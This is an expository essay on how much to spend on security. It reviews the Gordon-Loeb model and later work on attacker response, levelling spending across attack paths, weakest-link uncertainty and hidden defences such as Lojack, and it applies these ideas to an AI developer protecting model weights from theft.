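The firm's best choice is to spend $100,000, or 25% of the original expected loss. On this curve, the best share never exceeds 25%, whatever the numbers. Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves, *v*/(1 + *az*)ᵇ with *b* at least 1, and *v* raised to the power *az* + 1. In both, the best spending is always below 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss.

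In the second family, the most vulnerable information may not be worth protecting. With the same *a* and an *L* of $400,000, spending pays only if the vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. Gordon and Loeb's example is the news that a company wants to sell one of its divisions. So many employees and business contacts could leak it that even mild secrecy may cost too much.

Other mathematicians later extended the 37% rule. According to Ebel and Mitra, it holds for any curve on which each further dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the dollar before. The reason takes only a few steps. Let *z*₀ be the best spending and *h* the share of the remaining risk that the last worthwhile dollar removes. Every earlier dollar removed at least that share, so the remaining risk *S* is at most *v* × e^(−*hz*₀). The last dollar also saves exactly one dollar, so *hSL* = 1. Combining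 the two gives

*z*₀ / (*vL*) ≤ ln(*x*) / *x*, where *x* = *hvL*

and ln(*x*)/*x* is never more than 1/e.

### What the 37% rule takes for granted

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the rule held for every curve that met their conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), showed that it does not. His curves allow a firm to buy complete security at some price *b*:

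*S* = *v*(1 − *z*/*b*)ᵏ for spending up to *b*, and zero after that

As *k* falls towards 2, the best spending can approach 50% of the expected loss. A small change to the tail of these curves makes them satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions. Letting *k* fall towards 1 breaks only a technical smoothness condition, and the best spending can then approach 100% of the expected loss.

The optimal spending is near 100% of the expected loss when the curve is almost a straight line, so that each dollar removes about as much risk as the one before. Suppose a firm on such a curve can eliminate an expected loss of $400,000 for $390,000. It has no reason to stop halfway, so it should spend the whole $390,000, or 97.5% of the expected loss.

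Willemson also pointed out that nobody had shown that the risk at any real company follows either of Gordon and Loeb's families. Gordon and Loeb had assumed diminishing returns from the start. In *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), they and a co-author defended this assumption by arguing that sensible managers buy the measures with the largest benefits first.

This defence is reasonable when the benefit of each measure does not depend on the others. But if a house has two doors, a lock on the back door is worth little until the front door has one too. The owner cannot rank the two locks in advance, and the second one bought can be worth more than the first.

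Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that their model covers a single threat, leaves out catastrophic losses, and assumes the firm has no fixed costs. Including fixed costs would raise the best share. In the model, the firm's spending also has no effect on how often anyone attacks or how hard they try. Willemson noted that the model counts how security spending can make an attack less likely to succeed, but not how it can make the attack more expensive.

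### When the attacker responds

Ebel and Mitra add a reacting attacker to Gordon and Loeb's model. The attacker makes as many attempts as the prize justifies and gives up when an attempt costs more than it is likely to bring in. The defender takes this behavior into account when deciding how much to spend.

Suppose a breach would cost the defender $1 million and be worth $1 million to the attacker, who pays $100,000 per attempt. Security spending reduces vulnerability as in the table above, but the starting vulnerability is 75%. If the defender expected exactly one attack, the optimal spending under Gordon and Loeb's formula would be $174,000.

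| Defender spends | Chance each attempt works | Attempts worth making | Chance of a break-in | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | $928,000 |
| $174,000 | 27% | 3.6 | 69% | $861,000 |
| $400,000 | 15% | 3.0 | 38% | $785,000 |
| $688,000 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | $688,000 |

Here the defender should spend $688,000, almost four times as much as the formula recommends. Returns hardly diminish before the attacker gives up, with each $100,000 reducing the chance of a break-in by 13 or 14 percentage points. Any spending after that is wasted. The underlying curve still flattens, but as attempts become less likely to work, the attacker gains less from compensating with extra ones.

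Nearly constant returns make the decision very sensitive to price. If the same measures cost twice as much, each dollar would save about 70 cents, and the defender would do best to buy none of them. Ebel and Mitra found that the best policy is either to deter the attacker completely, to spend nothing, or to spend some amount in between. A small change in the starting vulnerability can change which of these is best. The best level of spending was generally well above the amount given by Gordon and Loeb's model. These results depend on the defender knowing what the prize is worth to the attacker and what an attempt costs.

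### Raising the cheapest path, then the tied ones

Ebel and Mitra's attacker has only one path. The invented example from the first section has three: tricking an engineer costs $0.2 million, software exploits cost $1 million and bribing an insider costs $3 million. Suppose each dollar the developer spends defending against one of these paths adds a dollar to the attacker's cost of using it and leaves the cost of the other two unchanged.

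If the developer spends $5 million on preventing trickery, that path will cost the attacker $5.2 million, so the attacker will use exploits instead, for $1 million. The first $0.8 million of the spending raises the cost of theft from $0.2 million to $1 million, and the other $4.2 million does not raise it further. Dividing the $5 million equally among the three paths would be better, but would raise the cost of theft to only $1.87 million.

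The best method is levelling, in which the developer spends on the path that is cheapest to attack until attacking it costs as much as attacking the next cheapest, then raises the cost of the tied paths together.

| Stage | Paths raised together | Spending in this stage | Cost of theft afterwards | Rise per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trickery | $0.8m | $1m | $1.00 |
| 2 | Trickery and exploits | $4m | $3m | $0.50 |
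| 3 | All three | $0.2m | $3.07m | $0.33 |

No other way of spending $5 million does better. To bring the cost of theft up to some level *T*, the developer has to lift every cheaper path to *T*, and the least it can spend is the total of the gaps:

spending needed = sum of (*T* − cost of path) over every path that costs less than *T*

When *k* paths are tied as the cheapest for an attacker, raising the cost of all of them by a dollar takes *k* dollars, so each dollar spent on security raises the cost of theft by 1/*k* of a dollar. Returns diminish because more and more paths have to be strengthened at once, even though a dollar always adds the same amount to the cost of any one path. If 38 paths were tied, as many as there are attack vectors on RAND's list, each dollar would raise the cost of theft by less than three cents. A control on a step that all the paths share would raise their costs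 together, so the spending wouldn't have to be divided among them.

Under this rule, once trickery and exploits each cost an attacker $1 million, spending more to defend against only one of them doesn't raise the cost of theft. A manager who assesses staff training and better software separately will find that neither raises that cost and may reject both, even though buying them together would raise it.

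In practice, a dollar of defence won't add exactly a dollar to the attacker's costs. Login keys can be cheap and very effective against trickery, while protection against bribery may require higher pay, background checks and restrictions on what employees can reach. If a dollar spent on path *i* adds *rᵢ* dollars to its cost, then for *k* tied paths

rise in the cost of theft per dollar = 1 / (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*rₖ*)

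Suppose that a dollar of security spending adds $10 to an attacker's cost of trickery, $1 to the cost of exploits and $0.50 to the cost of bribery. If all three paths are equally expensive, the developer keeps them equal by putting 65 cents of each dollar into preventing bribery, where a dollar has the least effect, 32 cents into software and 3 cents into preventing trickery. Each dollar then raises the cost of theft by 32 cents. Nobody has good estimates of these rates for an AI developer, and Willemson left the conversion of a defender's money into an attacker's costs for later research.

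### How a budget turns the curve into steps

Raising the cost of theft reduces the expected loss only if it changes what some attacker does. An agency willing to spend $10 million will steal the weights whether the cheapest path costs $1 million or $9 million. To stop it, the developer has to raise the cost of all three paths above $10 million. If each dollar spent on security adds a dollar to the cost of one path, reaching $10 million takes $9.8 million for trickery, $9 million for exploits and $7 million for bribery, or $25.8 million in total. If the developer spends $25 million, theft costs about $9.7 million, which the agency can still afford.

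Most developers face more than one kind of attacker. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that a criminal syndicate with $1 million will attack and a 5% chance that the agency with $10 million will, but never both in the same year. A theft would cost the developer $1 billion.

| Levelled spending | Cost of theft | Who can still afford it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $0.8m | $0.2m to $1m | Syndicate and agency | $150m |
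| $0.8m to $25.8m | $1m to $10m | Agency | $50m |
| More than $25.8m | More than $10m | Neither | $0 |

The return on each further dollar is zero at first, very large as spending passes $0.8 million, zero for the next $25 million, and then large again as spending reaches $25.8 million. Beyond that it is zero unless an attacker with a bigger budget targets the developer. By the same calculation, stopping an operation with a $1 billion budget would take about $3 billion, and is possible only if the developer can harden every path to that extent.

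Gordon and Loeb's rule of spending until the next dollar saves less than a dollar fails on a curve like this. The first dollar saves nothing, so a developer that followed the rule would never start. The developer needs to compare whole steps instead. Going from $0.8 million to $25.8 million costs $25 million and saves $50 million, so it is worthwhile. If the agency had only a 1% chance of attacking, the same step would save $10 million, and the developer should stop at $0.8 million. Spending $20 million would be a mistake in either case, because the developer would pay for most of the step without getting any of the saving.

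Real steps are less sharp than this, partly because attacks succeed or fail by chance. Suppose the agency makes many cheap, independent attempts and stops when it has spent its budget *B*. If the cost of theft, *C*, is the average amount it would have to spend to succeed, its chance of getting the weights is about 1 − e^(−*B*/*C*). A budget of $10 million gives the following results.

| Cost of theft | Levelled spending | Chance the agency succeeds | Percentage points removed per extra $1m |
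|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2m | $0 | 100% | — |
| $1m | $0.8m | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |
| $3m | $4.8m | 96% | 0.9 |
| $5m | $10.8m | 86% | 1.7 |
| $10m | $25.8m | 63% | 1.6 |
| $20m | $55.8m | 39% | 0.8 |

The step has become a slope that is shallow at first, then steeper, then shallow again. A developer that does not know the agency's exact budget faces a similar slope, because any increase in the cost of theft might be the one that pushes it above that budget. Willemson mentions that Hausken had earlier used S-shaped curves of this kind to break the 37% limit.

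The table also shows that stopping at $25.8 million is unsafe if luck plays a large part, because an agency whose budget equals the average cost of success still gets the weights 63% of the time.

### What an unfinished defence still buys

If the developer has spent $20 million on levelling, a theft costs about $8.1 million. That stops everyone with less than $8 million to spend, but not the agency with $10 million. Stopping these smaller attackers could matter more than stopping the agency if the developer is wrong about who wants its weights.

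The theft also uses more of the agency's resources. An agency with $100 million a year could pay for 100 operations at $1 million each but only 12 at $8.1 million, so each operation has to be worth more to the agency. The higher cost helps least when the attacker wants the weights more than anything else or, like the top cyber powers, has a lot of spare capacity.

Harder paths often take longer too, and a frontier model is worth less to a thief with each month of delay.

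Each extra step an attacker must take gives the defender another chance to notice the intrusion. If each step independently has a 10% chance of raising an alarm, a three-step path raises at least one alarm 27% of the time and a six-step path 47% of the time. An alarm is useful only if it comes early enough for someone to act before the theft is complete. Physical security engineers call detection this early "timely detection."

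For example, suppose that guards arrive ten minutes after an alarm, and that a thief needs two minutes to get over the fence, five to break through the door and twelve to open the vault. If the alarm sounds when the thief breaks through the door, the guards arrive with two minutes to spare. If it sounds only when the vault opens, they arrive too late. Making the vault twice as strong would not help then, because the guards still wouldn't be alerted until it opened. A cheap sensor on the door would get them there in time without any change to the vault.

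An unfinished defence is therefore worth something, but how much depends on more than the cost of theft, including how fast the prize loses value and how quickly the defender responds. A developer that has spent $20 million but cannot respond to alarms may have gained very little against the agency.

### Chance and choice

Levelling can direct money away from the places where it prevents the most expected harm, which would be wasteful if threats were accidental. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compares random threats with an adversary who chooses where to strike. The best policy against random threats is to concentrate spending on the sites where it has the most effect, whereas the best policy against an adversary is to spread the money so as to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing a budget in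 proportion to risk.

The answers can differ widely. Suppose a city has $6 million to protect three sites, and each dollar it spends at a site prevents a dollar of damage there. A disaster would do $9 million of damage at a power station, $6 million at a bridge and $3 million at a warehouse. The chances of a flood at these sites this year are 1%, 3% and 2% respectively.

| How the city spends $6m | Expected flood damage | Damage from an attacker who picks the worst site |
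|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | $330,000 | $9m |
| All on the bridge | $150,000 | $9m |
| In proportion to the possible damage | $220,000 | $6m |
| Levelled: $4.5m on the power station, $1.5m on the bridge | $240,000 | $4.5m |

The best plan against floods does nothing to limit the damage from an attacker, who chooses the power station. The plan that best limits that damage is the worst of the three against floods. The city is trying to lower the highest damage an attacker can cause, which reverses the cost-of-theft calculation, where the developer tries to raise the lowest cost of theft.

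Brown and Cox (2011) argued in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that estimating the probability of an attack on each site, as one would for a flood, is generally unjustified because terrorists can research their options before deciding what to do. If a city protects a bridge because an attack there seems likely, the attacker can learn this and go elsewhere, and the estimate that justified the spending is no longer accurate.

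*Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) models an attacker and defender who choose at the same time, so the attacker doesn't see the defences first. The defender still does best by levelling, and would lose nothing if the attacker learned of the defences, since the attacker could do no more damage at any other site than at the levelled ones. This assumes that the attacker already knows how much damage each site could suffer. An attacker who doesn't yet know the paths into a network would still benefit from seeing the defender's plans.

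Levelling also suits a defender whose budget arrives in stages. With only one kind of resource, such as money, a larger budget never requires moving what the defender has already spent. Golany and colleagues showed that with two kinds, it can. In their example, one site faces damage of 2 and another faces damage of 1. One unit of resource A can prevent 1 at the first site or 0.6 at the second, so the defender uses it at the first and leaves both facing 1.

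The defender then receives two units of resource B, each able to prevent damage of 0.8 at the first site or 0.2 at the second. If the defender leaves A where it is, the lowest possible damage is 0.68. If it moves A to the second site and uses all of B at the first, the damage falls to 0.4 at both. A company that hires security engineers before guards may similarly need to reassign the engineers once the guards arrive.

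In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007), the political scientist Robert Powell extended the analysis to threats that are partly deliberate and partly natural. Disease is one example, because a government has to prepare for both bioterrorism and ordinary outbreaks. Powell also considered sites that need separate protection, measures such as border defence that protect every site, and a defender who is unsure which targets the terrorists prefer.

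Powell's later paper *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* deals with a defender who must commit resources before the attacker chooses a target. The defender does best by making the attacker's most attractive option as unattractive as possible. This depends on what each target is worth to the attacker, which may differ from what the defender would lose. A developer might lose more from the theft of its customers' records than of an old model, but it should not divide its defences on that basis if the thief wants only the model.

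### Balanced protection

People who guard nuclear material reached a similar conclusion through engineering practice. Training material from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, lists "balanced protection" among the requirements of a good design. A system is balanced when every path is about equally hard for the adversary. If a vault has a steel door and plaster walls, a thicker door would not make it more secure, because an intruder could go through the walls.

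The requirements of depth and balance complement each other, because depth adds layers to a path and balance ensures that no path is much easier for an attacker than the rest.

Sandia also tells designers to judge the whole system by how well it defeats a defined adversary, rather than by the quality of its parts. The Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, a professional body, recommends assuming that adversaries will use their best path, strategy and scenario.

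A system that is balanced against one attacker can be badly unbalanced against another, so it matters which adversary is defined. After the developer spends $5 million on levelling, each of the three paths in the example costs an outside syndicate about $3.07 million, but a senior researcher with access to the weights may still need to spend only $0.1 million to copy them out. The developer has to do a separate calculation for insiders, because spending that helps against one kind of attacker may do nothing against the other.

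### Passwords that are too strong and too weak

Passwords are a real example of a long stretch in which extra security brings no benefit. In *Pushing on String*, Florêncio, Herley and Paul van Oorschot pointed out that attackers guess passwords in two very different ways.

In an online attack, the attacker enters guesses on the real login page, where the site can slow or block them. In an offline attack, the attacker has stolen the site's file of scrambled passwords and can test guesses on their own computers. The researchers estimate that an online attacker will make at most about a million guesses per account, while a serious offline attacker will make at least about 10¹⁴, or 100 million times as many.

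A password that can withstand a million guesses is safe from the online attack. Making it stronger achieves nothing until it can withstand 10¹⁴ guesses, because no attack falls in between. The following table applies these figures to passwords made of random lower-case letters, which are much stronger than passwords of the same length that people choose.

| Random letters | Chance of falling to a million guesses | Chance of falling to 10¹⁴ guesses |
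|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 0.3% | 100% |
| 9 | Almost 0 | 100% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 71% |
| 12 | Almost 0 | 0.1% |

Lengthening a password from four letters to six stops nearly all online attacks. Going from six to nine makes it harder to remember but adds almost no protection, while going from nine to twelve stops nearly all offline attacks.

A company can also waste effort protecting accounts that an attacker doesn't need. The researchers suggest that an attacker who controls about 10% of the accounts in a company's network can already reach nearly everything, and that the real figure is probably lower. They cite the 2011 break-in at the security company RSA, which began with phishing e-mails to two small groups of employees. Once the weakest tenth of passwords have been compromised, the strength of the rest makes little difference to the company, although it can still protect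 users who have the same password elsewhere.

Few organisations cross the gap. At Carnegie Mellon University, where passwords needed at least eight characters and had to include four kinds of character, 48% would have been guessed within 10¹⁴ attempts. Another study tested eight sets of password rules, and more than a tenth of passwords were guessed within 10¹¹ attempts under each set. By the researchers' reasoning, organisations with strict rules were no safer from offline attacks than those with lax ones, and their users had done extra work for nothing.

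The boundaries of the gap are rough estimates and vary between sites. Offline attacks are also less common than the demands on users suggest. Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot, in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, found that such attacks occurred in only a minority of recently reported breaches. For a site that faces only online guessing, any password strength past the start of the gap adds no protection.

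Administrators can do better by reducing the number of guesses an attacker can make than by asking users to choose passwords strong enough to survive offline guessing. *Pushing on String* recommends banning common passwords, limiting the rate of guesses, and scrambling stored passwords repeatedly so that each offline guess takes longer. If a site allowed only 1,000 online guesses per account, an attacker would guess a password of four random letters 0.2% of the time instead of always. If each offline guess took 1,000 times as much computing, the same attacker could make only 10¹¹ guesses and would guess a nine-letter password about 2% of the time, so the three extra letters that had added almost no protection would stop most offline attacks.

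## Spending when the weakest link is unknown

Levelling requires a defender to know what each path would cost an attacker. Most defenders have only a rough idea, and an attacker who has studied the target may know better. In 2009, Böhme and Moore published a model of this problem called the iterated weakest link, using the British banks' experience with chip and PIN as their example. They found that a defender who can absorb a loss and repair the damage often does best by leaving some weaknesses open until someone attacks them. Waiting is a poor strategy for a defender who could not recover from a single theft.

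### Attack, repair and attack again

The model has one asset and *n* threats, each with a matching defence. The defender ranks the threats by how much it expects each attack to cost. The true costs differ from these estimates by random amounts, so the ranking may be wrong. The attacker knows the true costs. Each round has three steps:

1. The defender chooses which defences to pay for.
2. The attacker finds the cheapest attack that no defence covers, and carries it out if it pays.
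3. The defender takes the loss, learns which threat was the weakest link, and can defend against it from the next round on.

In Böhme and Moore's example, the asset is worth $1 million and each successful attack causes a $25,000 loss. The defender faces 25 threats, and expects the cheapest to cost the attacker $15,000 and each of the others to cost $1,000 more than the one before. *The Days Before Zero Day* (Heitzenrater, Böhme and Simpson, 2016), which extends the model, reports that the game lasts 25 rounds and that a defence costs $1,000 a round.

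Defences can also get in each other's way. A new firewall, for example, may block the monitoring software that the company already uses until someone reconfigures both. Böhme and Moore therefore add an extra cost for each pair of defences, and their published results fit a charge of $100 a pair. The total for *k* defences is then

cost per round = $1,000 × *k* + $100 × *k*(*k* − 1)/2

Each new defence costs $100 more than the last because it forms a pair with every existing one, but still raises the cost of the cheapest remaining attack by only $1,000.

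| Defence added | Its cost per round | Cheapest remaining attack | Rise in the attacker's cost per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $1,000 | $16,000 | $1.00 |
| 6th | $1,500 | $21,000 | $0.67 |
| 11th | $2,000 | $26,000 | $0.50 |
| 16th | $2,500 | $31,000 | $0.40 |

Gordon and Loeb had to assume diminishing returns, but here diminishing returns follow from the cost of making controls work together. If the controls helped each other instead, the added cost for each pair of controls would be negative and spending would have increasing returns.

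A defender who knows the true cost of each attack needs 11 defences. The eleventh-cheapest attack costs $25,000, so an attacker would only break even on it, but the best plan covers it too. The 11 defences cost $16,500 a round and prevent a loss of $25,000, a return of 51.5%.

### One chance to defend, or many

Böhme and Moore compared a defender who must choose all its defences at the start with one who can add more after each attack. The table shows the best plan for each defender. The first column gives the standard deviation of the true costs around the defender's estimates.

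| Uncertainty about each cost | One chance: defences | One chance: rounds with a successful attack | Can react: defences at the start | Can react: rounds with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| $1,000 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| $4,000 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| $8,000 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender that has only one chance to buy defences and faces a little uncertainty buys a twelfth as a precaution. With only 11, there would be an 18% chance that one of the remaining attacks was cheap enough to be profitable. The twelfth costs $2,100 a round and cuts that chance to 2.4%, which saves about $3,900.

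When the uncertainty is $4,000, 11 defences leave a 79% chance that the attacker still has a profitable option. They would cost $16,500 a round and save only about $5,200. Fourteen defences would cost $23,100 and save about $16,100, and 15 would cost more than the attack itself. The defender does best by buying none and accepting the loss every round.

A defender who can react has a reason to keep defending, because each attack identifies a weakness worth fixing. The eleventh threat shows why starting with fewer defences also saves money. The attack is expected to cost the attacker $25,000, so with any uncertainty it has an even chance of being profitable. Defending against it from the start costs $2,000 a round, or $50,000 over the 25-round game. If the defender waits and the attack comes in the first round, the defender loses $25,000 and then pays $48,000 for the defence over the other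 24 rounds, a total of $73,000. The chance of this is only 50%, so waiting costs $36,500 on average.

With uncertainty of $1,000, the ability to react raises the return on security spending from 31.2% to 52.8%, even though more attacks succeed. Böhme and Moore conclude that some breaches in the news may be side effects of a sensible strategy rather than engineering failures. They add that the model includes only the defender's own losses, so the best strategy for a company may still be bad for its customers or the public.

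Sunk costs weaken the case for waiting. Böhme and Moore found that when changing the defences carries a one-off cost, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them at the start. For the eleventh threat, if adding a defence later cost an extra $30,000, waiting would cost $51,500 on average, more than defending from the start.

### A defender who starts with nothing

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) gives the defender even less information. The defender does not know what the attacker wants, and learns that a step exists only after an attacker has used it. The attacker, however, can see exactly how the defender has divided its budget.

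After each attack, the defender moves some of its budget towards the steps the attacker used. Each known step gets a share in proportion to

(1/*β*) raised to the power (number of attacks that used the step / *w*)

where *w* measures how hard the step is to defend and *β*, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the defender reacts. A smaller *β* means a stronger reaction. Suppose 1/*β* is 1.5 and two steps are equally hard to defend. If attackers have used one of them three times and the other once, the first gets 69% of the budget and the second 31%.

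Barth and colleagues proved that, over enough rounds, the attacker's average profit against this defender approaches what it would have been against the best fixed defence chosen with complete knowledge of the system. But overreacting can leave the defender worse off. In one example, an attacker can break into a web server for a small reward and then go through it to a database for a larger one. Splitting the budget equally limits the attacker to $1 of reward per dollar spent. Moving the whole budget to the database lets the attacker into the web server for free, while moving it all to the web server lets the attacker earn $5 per dollar by going on to the database.

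The proof assumes the defender can survive many attacks, see how each one happened, and move its budget without penalty. Barth and colleagues give stolen credit card numbers as an example of a loss that is regrettable but does not end the business.

### When the first theft is the last

Theft of model weights is different because the developer cannot recall a copied file and the thief doesn't need to come back, so the first theft may cause the entire loss.

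Changing one assumption in Böhme and Moore's example shows how much this matters. In the modified version, the first successful attack costs the defender the full $1 million and ends the game. Everything else stays the same, including the attacker's gain of $25,000. The last column of the table gives the number of defences that then minimises spending plus expected loss.

| Uncertainty about each cost | Defences at the start if each attack takes $25,000 | Defences at the start if the first attack takes everything |
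|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 |
| $1,000 | 9 | 12 |
| $4,000 | 7 | 15 |
| $8,000 | 3 | 17 |

Uncertainty is a reason to buy more protection in advance if the defender cannot recover from an attack, though it was a reason to wait when recovery was possible. Defending against the eleventh threat costs $50,000 and the loss would be $1 million, so the defence is worth buying if the chance that the attack is profitable is above about 5%.

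Extra defences do not make the defender safe. With uncertainty of $4,000, the chance of theft is still 24% after 15 defences. With uncertainty of $8,000, it is 59% after 17, and the best plan is only slightly better than no protection. A state would also value frontier weights at far more than $25,000, which would make all 25 attacks worthwhile.

A developer whose model weights are stolen can still protect the next model's weights by closing the path the thief used. But it has to know about the theft, and it may not notice because copying a file leaves the original in place. In the BRICKSTORM cases, intruders went undetected for more than a year on average. A thief who stays undetected that long could steal the next model by the same path.

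Moving the budget is also harder than Barth and colleagues assume. A company can reassign an engineer from firewalls to databases quickly, but it can't easily rebuild a finished data centre or replace the chips in it. The sunk costs and the size of the loss are both reasons for an AI developer to pay for security before an attack.

### Learning without being robbed

A developer that cannot afford to learn from thefts needs another way to find its weakest link. Heitzenrater and colleagues added two stages to the iterated weakest-link model, both before a system goes into use. Reviewers look for mistakes in the design, and testers then look for mistakes in the finished code. This work makes the defender's estimates more accurate and removes some of the cheap attacks. In their model, the gap between the cost of one attack and the next becomes

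gap = $1,000 × √(1 + 0.6 × number of reviews + 0.3 × number of tests)

where 0.6 and 0.3 are the assumed effectiveness of a review and a test. With eight reviews and 24 tests, the gap grows from $1,000 to about $3,600. The four cheapest attacks then cost $15,000, $18,600, $22,200 and $25,800, so only three are profitable. The best number of defences at the start falls from 11 to three.

Early repairs are also cheaper. Heitzenrater and colleagues cite a survey in which fixing a software error during design cost five to seven times as much as fixing it while engineers were setting requirements, and fixing it once the system was in use cost 100 to 1,000 times as much.

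The exact numbers depend on formulas that Heitzenrater and colleagues chose for their general shape. They also took the effectiveness of reviews and tests from studies of ordinary software errors, and assumed that engineers correctly fix every error they find. A code review would also miss weaknesses outside the code, such as an engineer who could be bribed.

A red team, which attacks a system with its owner's permission, can examine the whole path into it. Researchers at Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing, which gave OpenAI the kind of information it might otherwise have got only from a thief. But a red team has less time and money than a state and may not know the same methods, so the easiest path it finds may not be the easiest for a state.

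A clean test result is therefore a weak reason to skip a defence when one theft can cost everything. Suppose a test of the eleventh threat detects a profitable attack nine times in ten when one exists. If the developer defends only when the test finds something, there is a 5% chance that the attack is profitable and the test misses it. That chance alone adds $50,000 to the expected loss, the same as the cost of the defence. Red teams are more useful for finding threats that nobody had listed.

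A company can learn real attackers' methods from incidents at other companies without suffering the loss itself. This works best when the companies use the same equipment and the victim reports quickly. If one company reports an intrusion through a particular firewall, others that use it can check theirs the same day. Reports are less useful against a thief who wants only one frontier model and has already stolen it from the first victim. They also omit attacks that nobody noticed.

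Failed attacks on the developer may be the best substitute for learning from a theft. If an alarm stops an intruder on an employee's laptop before they reach the weights, the developer learns how a real attacker got in. It can then use Barth and colleagues' method for the outer steps of an attack path, where it can survive a failure, as long as the steps closest to the weights are strong enough from the start.

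### Defences that a thief cannot see

Attackers can be uncertain too, and a defender can exploit this by hiding some of its controls. The best evidence comes from Lojack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car, and thieves cannot tell which cars have one. When an owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and track the car.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, studied how car theft changed as Lojack spread. Lojack started in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. Ayres and Levitt used data from 1981 to 1994 for 57 cities with more than 250,000 people, according to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study.

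*Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the US economics research organisation NBER, reports an estimate that every three Lojacks installed in central cities prevented one car theft a year. Other kinds of crime did not change noticeably. Car theft in Boston fell by 50% after Lojack arrived, but the device probably does not explain the whole fall, because crime rates were changing quickly in those years.

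These effects seem too large for a device that only about 2% of cars had after five years in a market. One explanation is that professional thieves steal many cars. If 3% of cars have a transmitter, a workshop that strips 50 stolen cars a year for parts has a 78% chance of receiving at least one car with a transmitter, and a workshop that strips 100 has a 95% chance. The police can then follow the signal to the workshop. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack helped the police break up 53 such workshops.

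Lojack's buyers received less than 10% of its total benefit. Their cars were no less likely to be stolen, although the police recovered 95% of stolen cars that had the device, compared with about 60% of stolen cars overall. Most of the benefit went to other car owners, because thieves had to assume that any car might have the device. Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas one more Lojack benefits society by up to 15 times its cost, and concluded that people buy too few.

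The same device had a different effect in Mexico, where thieves knew which cars to avoid. Ford installed Lojack in every new car of certain models in four states and advertised the fact. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records to compare thefts before and after. The risk of theft fell by 48% for the protected cars, or about 119 thefts a year. But thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by about 22 a year, so thieves replaced 18% of the prevented thefts with thefts in those states. There was no clear sign that they had switched to other models.

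A car owner would prefer the Mexican version because it sends thieves to other people's cars. An AI developer is like someone who owns every car in the city. If it puts hidden alarms on a few of its paths, an attacker has to treat all of them as risky, and the developer gets the whole benefit.

Rare hidden alarms work only if the attacker has to handle many things that might have one. If 3% of cars have hidden transmitters, a thief who steals one car faces only a 3% risk. An intruder looking for a model's weights may have to search many machines, just as a workshop may handle many stolen cars. If 3% of machines have hidden alarms, an intruder who has to search 50 will set off at least one alarm 78% of the time. The alarm also has to go off before the intruder copies the weights out.

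### Randomising the defence

A defender can also keep an attacker guessing by varying how much protection each target gets. Suppose a defender has to hold four targets and an attacker needs to take only one. Whoever commits more resources to a target wins it, and both sides lose whatever they commit. Winning is worth 40 tokens to the attacker.

If the defender always puts 20 tokens on each target, the attacker can commit 21 to any one of them and profit by 19. If the defender instead picks a random amount between 0 and 40 for each target, it still spends 20 per target on average. An attacker who commits *x* tokens to one target now wins *x*/40 of the time, which is worth *x* tokens on average, so the average profit is zero. Attacking several targets at once would lose money.

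*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2018) works out the theory for this kind of contest, including cases with several networks of targets. The attacker does best by striking in one place, chosen at random. *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) then tests whether people behave this way.

They compared two rules for deciding who wins a target. If the attacker commits *x* and the defender commits *y*, then

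chance that the defender holds the target = *y*ʳ / (*x*ʳ + *y*ʳ)

*r* is 1 under the lottery rule, so more resources only improve the odds, and infinite under the auction rule, so the larger amount always wins. The theory predicts that under the lottery rule attackers spread their resources equally across all targets, because the first few tokens on each target improve the odds the most.

The experiment had 96 students at Purdue University, 12 in each of eight sessions. Four sessions used each rule. Students met a new opponent in each of 40 periods and played both roles. The defender's prize was 200 tokens, and the attacker's was 40 in half of the periods and 80 in the other half. The instructions called the targets "boxes" and did not mention attack or defence.

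| Rule and attacker's prize | Attacker hit one target or none | Attacker hit all four | Defender covered all four | Defender covered none | Attacker won (theory) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, 40 | 89% | 6% | 87% | 6% | 33% (40%) |
| Auction, 80 | 81% | 12% | 62% | 30% | 68% (69%) |
| Lottery, 40 | 54% | 24% | 92% | 5% | 51% (52%) |
| Lottery, 80 | 51% | 32% | 84% | 12% | 68% (74%) |

Under the auction rule, the students behaved much as the theory predicts. Under the lottery rule, attackers still attacked one target or none more than half the time, although the theory says they should attack all four. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally focus on one target when one is enough to win. This may have lowered the attackers' earnings. If those who spent far too much are excluded, attackers with a prize of 40 would have earned an average of 3.8 tokens by attacking a single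 target and 6.7 by attacking all four, but the difference almost disappears when everyone is included.

Under the auction rule with the smaller prize, defenders committed an average of 24.4 tokens per target and attackers 4.4, yet the attackers still won a third of the time. When the attacker's prize doubled, defenders spent less because they gave up on all four targets five times as often. The theory predicts this too. These defenders resemble the defender in Böhme and Moore's model who has one chance and buys nothing.

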